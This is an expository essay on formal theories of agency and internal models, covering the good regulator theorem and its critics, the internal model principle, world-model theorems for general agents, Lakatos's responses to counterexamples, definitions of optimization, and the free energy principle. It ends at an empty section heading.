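Suppose a biologist calls a bacterium a utility maximizer. If the utility is the amount of sugar it absorbs, the claim is false if the bacterium swims away from sugar, which an experiment could show. But if the utility is some function of the bacterium's movements, chosen after watching it, no behaviour could show the claim to be false. For a fair test, the biologist has to decide which outcomes count as the same before looking at the behaviour.

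A vacuous representation can still be useful as notation. Some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with different x-values, so finding one that passes through ten points shows nothing about what produced them. A straight line through all ten would be informative, because few sets of ten points lie on a line. Similarly, the short description "it tries to win" is informative about a chess program because it helps us predict the program's moves in positions nobody has seen. By contrast, the function that the twitching robot maximizes is as long as the record of its twitches, and we can write it down only after they have happened.

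A theorem can exclude some things and still fail to capture agency, because it may exclude the wrong things. Most of the people who answered Allais's questions made choices that don't maximize expected utility over money, yet they are clearly agents. A defender can present the theorem as a standard of rational choice that people sometimes fail to meet, but then it doesn't define agency.

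## Must every good controller contain a model of what it controls?

In 1970 two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Agent theorists would like the title's claim to be true, because they could then infer something about an agent's internals from its success alone. The theorem is correct but much weaker than its title, and several people have since tried to prove something closer to the title.

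### What Conant and Ashby proved

Engineers often build a model of what they want to control, such as the traffic around an airport. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that this is necessary, not just useful. In their setting, a system is in some state that the controller, or regulator, did not choose. The regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

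Suppose the system's state is a disturbance of 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The regulator can respond with 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when we divide their sum by 3:

| | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Disturbance 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Disturbance 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always responds 0 leaves the outcome as uncertain as the disturbance, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. A regulator that responds to disturbances 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 2 and 1 makes the outcome 0 every time, so the outcome's entropy is zero.

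Suppose this second regulator tosses a coin between responses 2 and 0 whenever the disturbance is 1. The outcome is then 0 five times in six and 1 otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Choosing response 2 more often makes the common outcome even more common and lowers the entropy. The general proof uses the same step. If a regulator randomizes between two responses to the same disturbance, and these lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common overall always lowers the entropy.

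An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same result. Conant and Ashby called this randomness unnecessary complexity. The theorem establishes only that, once we remove it, the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, so its response is a function of the system's state.

### From a function to a model

Conant and Ashby counted the regulator as a model of the system because a function maps the system's states to the regulator's responses. This is a very weak requirement. If the outcome in the example were the difference between the disturbance and the response, the perfect regulator would just copy the disturbance. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that returns its input would count as a model of even a very complex system.

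A regulator can count as a model of a system even if it ignores that system. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the putter is a model of where the hole is.

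Conant and Ashby also wrote that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. In mathematics this normally means a perfect match, so that we can recover either from the other. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) objects that, in their usage, a constant function is isomorphic to every function.

Conant and Ashby saw that a theorem about models could be made true by the choice of definition. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map that shows only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that one could make almost any claim and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They thought their own definition was substantial enough to escape this charge. But they went on to conclude that the brain must model its environment. That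 conclusion is definitional fiat, because "model" in the theorem means only that the regulator's responses are a function of the system it regulates, and people who ask whether the brain models its environment mean something else.

"Good" has the same problem. In the example, responses 2, 1 and 0 to disturbances 0, 1 and 2 make the outcome 2 every time. If 0 is a safe landing and 2 is a crash, this regulator crashes every plane, yet the outcome's entropy is zero, so by that measure it is as good as a regulator that lands them all. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good events, such as the shots with which a hunter hits a pheasant, but switched to entropy because it applies even to outcomes that people can classify but not measure. Thobani reports a reviewer's more charitable reading, that the hard part is keeping the outcome within a narrow range and where the range lies is a matter of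 choice. That makes sense for a thermostat with a dial, but "good" in the title then means only "consistent".

The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state exactly. Conant and Ashby's diagrams show a regulator that receives information about whatever disturbs the system, but their proof lets it choose a response to each state directly. Wentworth notes that the proof still works if the regulator sees only evidence that is enough to work out the state. The regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the state and responded to it, though it may have gone from the evidence to the right response without working out the state.

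The proof also does not cover "every" good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that removing randomness always makes a regulator simpler, since a slightly noisy device may take less work to build.

The proof is only about a page long, and anyone who read it could have noticed these gaps. Yet the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and Thobani lists several authors who treat it as settling the matter. In 2013 the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors cited it as proof that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that help a person imagine possible futures. A 2020 paper of advice for new robotics students cited it to show that learning the best way to act entails learning a model. The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the proof in 2016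 and got stuck, because the paper doesn't clearly state its assumptions or its conclusion. Wentworth wrote that it may have the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Those who relied on the paper seem to have been citing its title, which was easy to remember and repeat.

### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control theorists arrived at a related but stronger result called the internal model principle. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes it informally as the claim that a good controller "incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track.

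Suppose the disturbance in the earlier example is no longer random but runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The regulator observes only the outcome, which it must keep at 0. While it succeeds, the outcome never changes, so its next response can depend only on its internal state. To produce the responses 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, its internal states must go around in a cycle of three, in step with the disturbance, so it needs at least three of them. If the regulator starts out of step, the first wrong outcome shows how far out it is, and it can correct itself.

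Wonham proves a general version for systems with finitely many states. It has four assumptions:

- The whole system eventually settles, so that the state of the outside world determines the state of everything else.
- Regulation is then perfect.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- The controller's states over time are enough to work out the state of the outside world.

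The controller's states therefore match those of the outside world one to one and change in step with them. This rules out, for example, the two-state regulator. If the outside world keeps changing, it also rules out a controller that stays in one state, like the putter.

The result also qualifies Conant and Ashby's claim that a regulator that relies on error can never remove all uncertainty about the outcome. They considered such regulation inferior because the error has to happen before the regulator can react. A cow, for example, does better by sensing cold air at its skin and producing heat before its blood cools. Their claim is true when the disturbances follow no pattern, but the three-state regulator makes at most one mistake.

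Critics say the principle assumes most of what it proves. Thobani points out that the first assumption already makes the controller's state a function of the outside world's, and that the third makes the controller run by itself. The theorem adds only that the function is one to one, and the fourth assumption nearly supplies that. He also argues that a bicycle's suspension spring satisfies the definition of a model, because the spring's length corresponds one to one with the height of the ground under the wheel. One possible reply is that Wonham's theorem is about an outside world whose present state fixes its next state, and the height of one bump does not fix the height of the next. But Thobani also makes a broader point that doesn't depend on the spring, which is that a model must make predictions about the system that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The three-state regulator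 meets that standard, since each state predicts the next disturbance and determines the response to it.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind follow easily from a more basic fact about probability, and that a controller needs to model only what affects the outcomes that matter for its goal. On that view, it is unsurprising that some AI programs learn to act well by trial and error without building an explicit model of their environment. The essay also reports that a friend and a teacher at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, did not recognize the internal model principle when asked about it, and that the teacher called it trivial after hearing an explanation.

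### Memory and many tasks

Wentworth wanted conditions under which a regulator must really build an internal model. In his setup, information arrives in two steps. The regulator first sees some evidence about the system and stores a summary of it. Later it learns which task it faces and must choose a response using only the summary and the task.

A gambler looks at the sky in the morning and will later be offered a bet on rain. Four kinds of sky are possible. Two of them mean a 20% chance of rain, one means 60% and one means 90%. If the only possible bet is at even odds, the gambler needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. If a second bet is also possible, and is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 75%, the gambler must also remember whether the chance was 60% or 90%. Remembering which of the two 20% skies it was never helps, so a gambler who uses as little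 memory as possible will treat them as the same.

The stored summary therefore has three values, one for each probability. In general, Wentworth proves that it corresponds exactly to the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence. He needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
- It has to store information before it knows the task.
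- It stores as little as possible.
- Whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best response.

This theorem rules out regulators that store too much, such as a gambler who remembers exactly how the sky looked, as well as those that store too little, so it is far more informative than the original. It also explains why a model might be useful, because an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do must keep any information that could matter later.

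Real brains and programs don't meet the theorem's conditions, however, because they neither make perfect decisions nor use as little memory as possible. The conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, since the gambler could store the letters A, B and C instead of the numbers 20, 60 and 90, as long as the rest of the system reacted correctly to each letter. Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem leaves the encoding open. In a comment on *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, he agreed completely with its criticism of the original theorem and partly agreed that the criticism applied to his own.

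Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) keeps entropy as the measure of success but extends the original theorem to cases where the regulator has incomplete evidence and chance affects the outcome. Wentworth had been unsure whether this could work. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can find the best response to each piece of evidence separately, but when it minimizes entropy, the best response to one piece can depend on its responses to the others. In the example of the three disturbances, the best response to disturbance 1 is 2 if the regulator turns the other two disturbances into outcome 0, but 0 if it turns them into outcome 1. Harwood proves that the best regulator without needless randomness still responds in a fixed way to its evidence, and gives the same response to any two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior. He also drops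 an assumption that Conant and Ashby made for convenience, that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest possible entropy. The example violates it because a regulator can hold the outcome at 0, 1 or 2.

Harwood states that his theorem concerns behaviour and implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure. One reader objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything and that the theorem does not cover it, and asked for a practical example of something the theorem does cover. Harwood answered that the theorem is a toy model and that he doubted he could produce an example that met all the reader's objections.

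### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconcile these robots with the old slogan that every good controller must contain a model by changing what it means to have one. Baez and Wentworth had shown that the 1970 theorem does not cover every good regulator, but the 2025 theorem does.

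In Virgo and colleagues' theory, a controller and its environment affect each other step by step, and an observer decides which combinations of their states are good. The controller is a good regulator if there is some collection of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside it. The observer can then interpret each state of the controller as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change sensibly. After each observation, the controller rules out whatever is no longer possible, although it may also forget things it knew.

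For the three-state regulator, the collection contains the three combinations in which its internal state is synchronized with the disturbance. Each internal state then represents certainty about the disturbance, and these beliefs follow the cycle.

Consider a controller with only one internal state, which always responds 0, so that the outcome equals the disturbance. Suppose the disturbance dies away by itself, with 2 turning into 1, 1 turning into 0, and 0 staying at 0. The observer counts outcomes 0 and 1 as good. Once the disturbance is 0 or 1 it never becomes 2, so this controller is a good regulator, and the observer can say the controller believes that the disturbance is 0 or 1. A person who started with that belief would know one step later that the disturbance is 0. The controller has nowhere to record this, but the definition permits forgetting, so its belief stays "0 or 1" forever.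 Another observer could choose the smaller collection in which the disturbance is already 0 and say that the same controller is permanently certain of that, which also satisfies the theorem.

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as their example of a one-state controller. They accept that the theorem attributes a model to it, but they call the model trivial and advise against taking it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose internal states change with each clue.

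The theorem states that a controller is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it in this way, so it excludes no good regulator. It resembles the result that any system maximizes some utility function over complete histories. But Virgo and colleagues say plainly that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the controller. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to begin by building a model. Their theory would become informative with a measure of how far a controller's attributed beliefs depend on its internal state, which they leave for later work. So far, the theorem covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

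Their work extends *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which gave a similar reading of the control theorists' result. That version required the controller to fully observe what it regulated, which few animals or robots can do.

### Agents that can handle many changes

Other researchers require more of the agent and reach stronger conclusions. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

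The basic method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and the usual chance of rain is 20%. We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will seed the clouds and make rain certain. The chance of rain is then q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which passes one half when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees the agent start carrying the umbrella at that point can calculate the 20% without looking at the weather. We can also tell the agent that someone has forced a barometer's needle to "low". If the agent's switching point doesn't move, it is treating the barometer as something that doesn't cause rain. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with rain would carry an umbrella because of the forced reading, which is no evidence of rain.

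Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind recover the causal graph and its probabilities, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if it is nearly optimal. They assume that the agent's choice doesn't affect the variables it is reasoning about, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, and that the best choice is not the same in every version of the environment. The first assumption excludes most of what we think of as control, since a thermostat changes the temperature it responds to.

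Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that restriction. Their agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are made up of steps and can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm". The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. It need not satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

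Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 80% of the time, and we want to estimate that probability from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then open the door on at most k of its next ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it on more than k. The chance of opening the door at most seven times is 32%, and at most eight times 62%, so a competent robot raises its right arm when k is 7 and its left arm when k is 8. Its choice switches at k = 8, and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.8.

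Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure recovers the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate for the door is within about 0.06. For an event with probability 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. Competent agents can therefore be ignorant of rare events, which may be the ones that matter most in practice.

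The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at long tasks while acting as if the door opened 30% of the time. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from such an agent. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, the agent pushes, whether the two chances are 80% and 30% or 50% and 10%. In experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, and they remained accurate even when the agents fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes.

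Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects that real environments are often only partly visible and that many agents choose partly at random, and extends the theorem to both cases. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the left arm and the right would achieve at least half the best possible chance on every goal of this type without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also proves the result using simpler goals that combine only two sequences of successes and failures, whereas the robot's goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten.

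Richens and colleagues reasonably take "model" to mean a set of transition probabilities that someone could use to plan. But Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term remains loosely defined and also covers simulators and systems that generate future observations and actions together.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct the environment. They do not show that the agent stores or consults a model. The theorem would apply to a lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history, as well as to a robot that planned ahead.

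But such a table would be impossibly large. A goal can accept any selection of the 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible selections, a number with 309 digits. Any real agent that handled them all would have to compress the table drastically, and knowing how often the door opens would be an obvious way to do it. This is Wentworth's idea that limited memory forces an agent to keep a model. But his proof only covers agents that make perfect decisions with the smallest possible memory, and the theorem about general agents doesn't limit memory. A theorem that combined competence at many tasks with a realistic limit on memory would come closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

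## What should happen to a definition of agency when a counterexample appears?

When a theorem about control has an awkward consequence, some theorists accept it, as Virgo and colleagues did with the doorstop, and others look for stricter conditions, as Wentworth did. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied reactions like these in geometry, where it is easier to see which of them led to progress.

### A formula about solids

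Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class arguing about a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. Count the vertices (corners), edges and faces of a solid with flat faces, and V − E + F seems always to equal 2. Some solids break the rule:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hole inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
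| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

The class begins with a proof based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the solid's surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Because one face is gone, we have to show that V − E + F equals 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel. Then remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total never changes. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1.

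Many good mathematicians thought this settled the matter. But in 1812 or 1813 Simon Lhuilier described the hollow cube, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

### Four ways to respond

One pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. Delta redefines a polyhedron as a surface, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra, one inside the other. When someone produces two pyramids that share a single edge, Delta adds a clause to exclude them, and then another to exclude the picture frame. A classmate sarcastically suggests ending the argument for ever by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. A footnote in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* shows that the mathematician R. Baltzer came close to seriously proposing this in 1860. Such a definition makes the formula true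 by definitional fiat, and Delta's added clauses gradually do the same.

Another pupil, Beta, accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim, a method Lakatos calls exception-barring. Beta first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, then has to add another exception for the joined pyramids. The small cube standing on a larger one is still a counterexample. Beta can restrict the claim further, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. That claim is true, but it leaves out the L-shaped block and doesn't explain why dents break the formula in some solids and not in others.

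The Teacher instead goes back to the proof and asks which step fails. A picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat, so the Teacher restricts the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way, and calls them simple. The small cube on the larger one is simple, but the proof fails at the next step. The top of the larger cube is a face shaped like a square ring, and one diagonal across a ring doesn't cut it in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that a diagonal always divides a face. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, because a hidden assumption of the proof (a lemma) becomes an explicit condition of the theorem. The two conditions exclude every failure in the table and keep the L-shaped block.

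Concept-stretching means applying a word to things its users did not have in mind. Late in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi argues that Delta had a point. Early writers on the formula thought of polyhedra as something like crystals, and the formula was true of all the solids they meant. The critics refuted it by stretching "polyhedron" to cover rings and hollow boxes.

Lakatos thought stretching a concept was productive when a theory can explain the new cases. Two separate U-shaped blocks have a combined V − E + F of 4. Gluing them together at one end removes two faces and equal numbers of vertices and edges, so the total falls to 2. Gluing the other ends together makes a picture frame, and the total falls to 0. The frame is then an example of a wider theorem, in which every hole through a solid lowers the total by 2. A cylinder has 3 faces, 2 edges and no vertices, which gives 1. We can call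 it a polyhedron, but no extension of this construction can produce it, because the construction starts from a vertex. Lakatos's pupils call such cases freaks and suspect that they belong to a different theory.

The Teacher prefers lemma-incorporation to the two kinds of barring because it makes use of the proof. Someone who bars monsters or lists exceptions never has to find out why the formula holds. With lemma-incorporation, each counterexample exposes an unnoticed assumption, and the resulting condition can rule out cases that nobody has thought of yet. The Teacher does not claim that this leads to certainty.

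Letting a proof reshape a definition changes the concept. After Cauchy's proof, a globe with countries drawn on it counts as a polyhedron just as a cube does, as long as no country forms a ring. Lakatos opposed requiring explication in Carnap's sense before research begins. He held that better concepts come out of attempts to prove and refute things, and Pi, a character in his dialogue, accepts that they may replace the old ones entirely. Strawson would say that the class in the dialogue has changed the subject. Few people mind about polyhedra, because nothing outside geometry depends on the word. But if someone proves that a machine is not an agent, people will draw conclusions about the machine, so the new concept has to stay close enough to the old one to support those conclusions.

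In *The concept of definition*, the computer scientist Paulson reads Lakatos's study as essentially about how hard it is to get definitions right, more than proofs. He recommends testing a definition by proving that some things satisfy it and others don't, which guards against vacuous results.

### The bottle cap, the liver and the ball

A popular definition says that a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* offers the cap on a bottle of water as a counterexample. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so by this definition the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, since a cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

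Defenders of the definition can easily reply with Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which counts something as an optimizer only if that is the simplest description of it, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan's second example, his liver, avoids this reply because it is complicated. Without his liver he would be dead and unable to earn money, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer, yet it is not trying to maximize his bank balance.

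One reader suggested a small change to the definition, so that it says such a system is downstream of an optimizer of the quantity it raises, because caps and livers are both products of real optimizers. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The reader then required the optimizer to have helped cause the system, and expected to need further conditions. This is exception-barring, and it runs into Beta's difficulty that nobody can tell when the list is complete.

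Filan's response is closer to what Lakatos calls surrender, which means dropping the refuted claim and starting again. He concludes that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Training a program by trial and error may produce one that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, perhaps the wrong one, and he wants a definition that would let us detect this by reading the code before we run it. In a later review of his essay, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that does this.

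Filan has since found a case in which the same definition fails the other way. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by the definition he isn't optimizing for a win, although he is thinking hard about how to get one. The definition's condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, and a longer list of exceptions could at best make it sufficient.

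In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even when something disturbs it. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we overwrite the guess while the program runs, it still reaches the same answer. A building site is similar, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. A satellite is not an optimizing system by this definition, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

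A ball in a valley also satisfies the definition, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we place it. Flint accepts that it counts, which makes this a case of concept-stretching. He adds that the ball is only a weak optimizing system, because a barrier on the slope would stop it, whereas a robot moving the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The wider concept also supplies a distinction most people would want. A tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different destination, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint calls the robot's property retargetability.

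Flint excludes the bottle cap for two closely related reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Excluding the cap this way is not monster-barring, because Flint needs the same two conditions to exclude the satellite. It isn't quite lemma-incorporation either, because no theorem depends on the conditions. They sort the examples well, but there is no proof that they are the right ones.

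Whether a system satisfies the definition also depends on how we describe it. If we shake the capped bottle and stand it upright, the water runs back to the bottom from wherever it splashed, so this system does satisfy the definition, with gravity playing the same role as in the valley. Flint uses moving billiard balls as an example of a system that does not optimize, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if the table has pockets and no friction, nearly every game ends with all the balls in the pockets, whatever we do to them on the way. A theorist who uses the definition has to say which configurations count as the target, just as someone who calls a bacterium a utility maximizer has to say which outcomes count as the same.

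Flint drops the question about the liver. He holds that a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that we cannot in general say which part does the optimizing, any more than we can say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That is reasonable for trees, which grow towards a mature shape without any one part directing the growth. It is a less satisfying answer to Filan, who wanted to know whether a particular program contains a search for good outcomes. Flint's concept covers the program and its surroundings together, so Strawson's complaint about changing the subject has some force here.

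A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that his definition is essentially what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in the larger set will also reach it after any push that leaves it inside that set. The reviewer's main objection was that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning condition, a theory of dangerous optimization would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming. Like the Teacher, the reviewer names the assumption that fails, and the suggestion helps with other definitions too.

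### A mouse in an empty maze

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. A mouse in a maze scores high if it always heads for the cheese and lowest if it wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this idea with altered versions of the maze.

In one version, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can do only one thing, so its behaviour is both random and optimal. MacDermott and colleagues answer this with a proof that nothing is goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The same theorem seems to cover this case, although Rajcic and Søgaard point out that whether it applies depends on how the modeller describes the case. For example,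 if the score also rewards arriving sooner, the mouse's choices affect the score.

In the most troublesome version, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so every behaviour scores zero. That is the right score for a mouse that doesn't care about cheese, but a hungry mouse that searches every corner also scores zero. To tell the two apart, we would have to watch them in mazes that contain cheese. Agency would then depend on behaviour across many situations, as Flint's reviewer proposed and as Kenton and colleagues had assumed when they moved the cheese.

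Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that deals with a related assumption. Comparing a mouse with a perfect cheese-seeker assumes that the mouse can do what the perfect one does. Everitt and colleagues first measure a system's abilities in controlled tests, then work out the best it could do with those abilities and check whether it does that. This makes a hidden assumption an explicit part of the measure, which is the closest any of these responses comes to lemma-incorporation.

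Rajcic and Søgaard have the most trouble answering an objection about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it would run the same way in each case. They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system. That seems too strong. If we swap the cheese for bread, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants food will behave differently. There will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested, but scientists face that problem with every property they measure.

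### Does everything with a boundary make inferences?

The free energy principle stretches a concept much further. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed it as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that remains distinct from its surroundings.

The central notion is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example.

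The principle concerns systems that have a Markov blanket and keep returning to a characteristic range of states. According to the principle, we can interpret the internal states of such a system as encoding probabilities about the outside. The internal and active states then change, on average, as if to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −log p(s) + D(q, p(outside | s)).

Here s is the state of the blanket and q is the encoded set of probabilities. The first term is large when s is improbable. The second measures how far q is from the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for the outside, given s. Suppose it is equally likely to be hot or cold outside, and a wall is warm three times in four when it is hot outside and one time in four when it is cold. If the wall is warm, the chance that it is hot outside is 0.75. A system that encodes 0.75 then has a free energy of 1 bit, and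 one that encodes 0.5 has about 1.21 bits. A system can therefore reduce its free energy by encoding better probabilities, or by acting so that its blanket is in a more probable state. Friston calls the first perception and the second action.

On this reading of "inference", even an unheated cellar infers the weather. Suppose its walls form a Markov blanket between the cellar and the weather. Over many years, whenever the walls are 4 degrees warmer than usual, the outdoor air is on average 8 degrees warmer than usual and the cellar 2 degrees warmer. If the same proportions hold at other wall temperatures, then at any wall temperature we can multiply the cellar's average departure from its usual temperature by four to get the average departure outdoors. The free energy principle does exclude some things. Friston has argued that a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because the flow of gas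 destroys any boundary almost at once. But for "inference" to keep its usual meaning, the principle would also have to exclude cases like the cellar.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), argue that the literature conflates two ideas. In Judea Pearl's work, a Markov blanket is part of a model, and researchers use it to identify which variables they can ignore. Friston's followers often treat it as a physical boundary, such as the edge of an organism. The mathematics of the first idea doesn't establish the second without further assumptions, since a researcher modelling the cellar could as easily draw the boundary at the plaster as at the bricks.

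Mel Andrews argues in *The Math is Not the Territory* (2021) that many admirers and critics of the free energy principle make the same mistake of treating a mathematical framework as a claim about the world. On this account, the principle does not describe any real thing until someone adds an interpretation, so it is a mistake to demand that it be falsifiable. By the same argument, the framework alone cannot show that brains or cells make inferences.

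Two other groups checked the mathematics. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai (2021) showed that different papers' definitions of the Markov blanket are not equivalent, and found counterexamples to an early version of the central result. They argued that even where the result holds, it does not sufficiently justify talk of Bayesian inference. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied simple linear systems and found that the required conditions hold only in a narrow range of cases, which excludes most systems whose perception and action work differently from each other. They also objected to a step that treats the motion of an average as if it were the average motion. In the cellar, the average air temperature for a given wall temperature changes as soon as the wall warms up, but the air takes hours to follow.

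Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr (2021) replied to Biehl and his co-authors that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and discussed which influences between the inside, the blanket and the outside the argument has to rule out. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues also proved a version for a class of random processes with stated conditions. These replies are lemma-incorporation, and they are the best argument that the stretching has been worthwhile, because people now have a theorem they can check.

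Another answer compares the principle with the principle of least action in physics. Physicists test whether a particular system behaves as a particular formula for the action predicts, not whether least action holds in general. On this view, "inference" means only that a system behaves as if it were inferring. That removes the objection about the cellar, but it also makes the conclusion much less surprising, just as the twitching robot's utility function made it less surprising that the robot was "maximizing". Most recently, Friston and colleagues have divided things with Markov blankets into kinds. Some have no active states, and the only candidate for agency is the kind they call strange, whose internal states are not directly affected by its own actions. A theory that separates stones from organisms in this way is more informative than one that describes both in the same terms, but we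 need evidence about organisms to judge whether it draws the line in the right place.

### Which throw broke the bottle?

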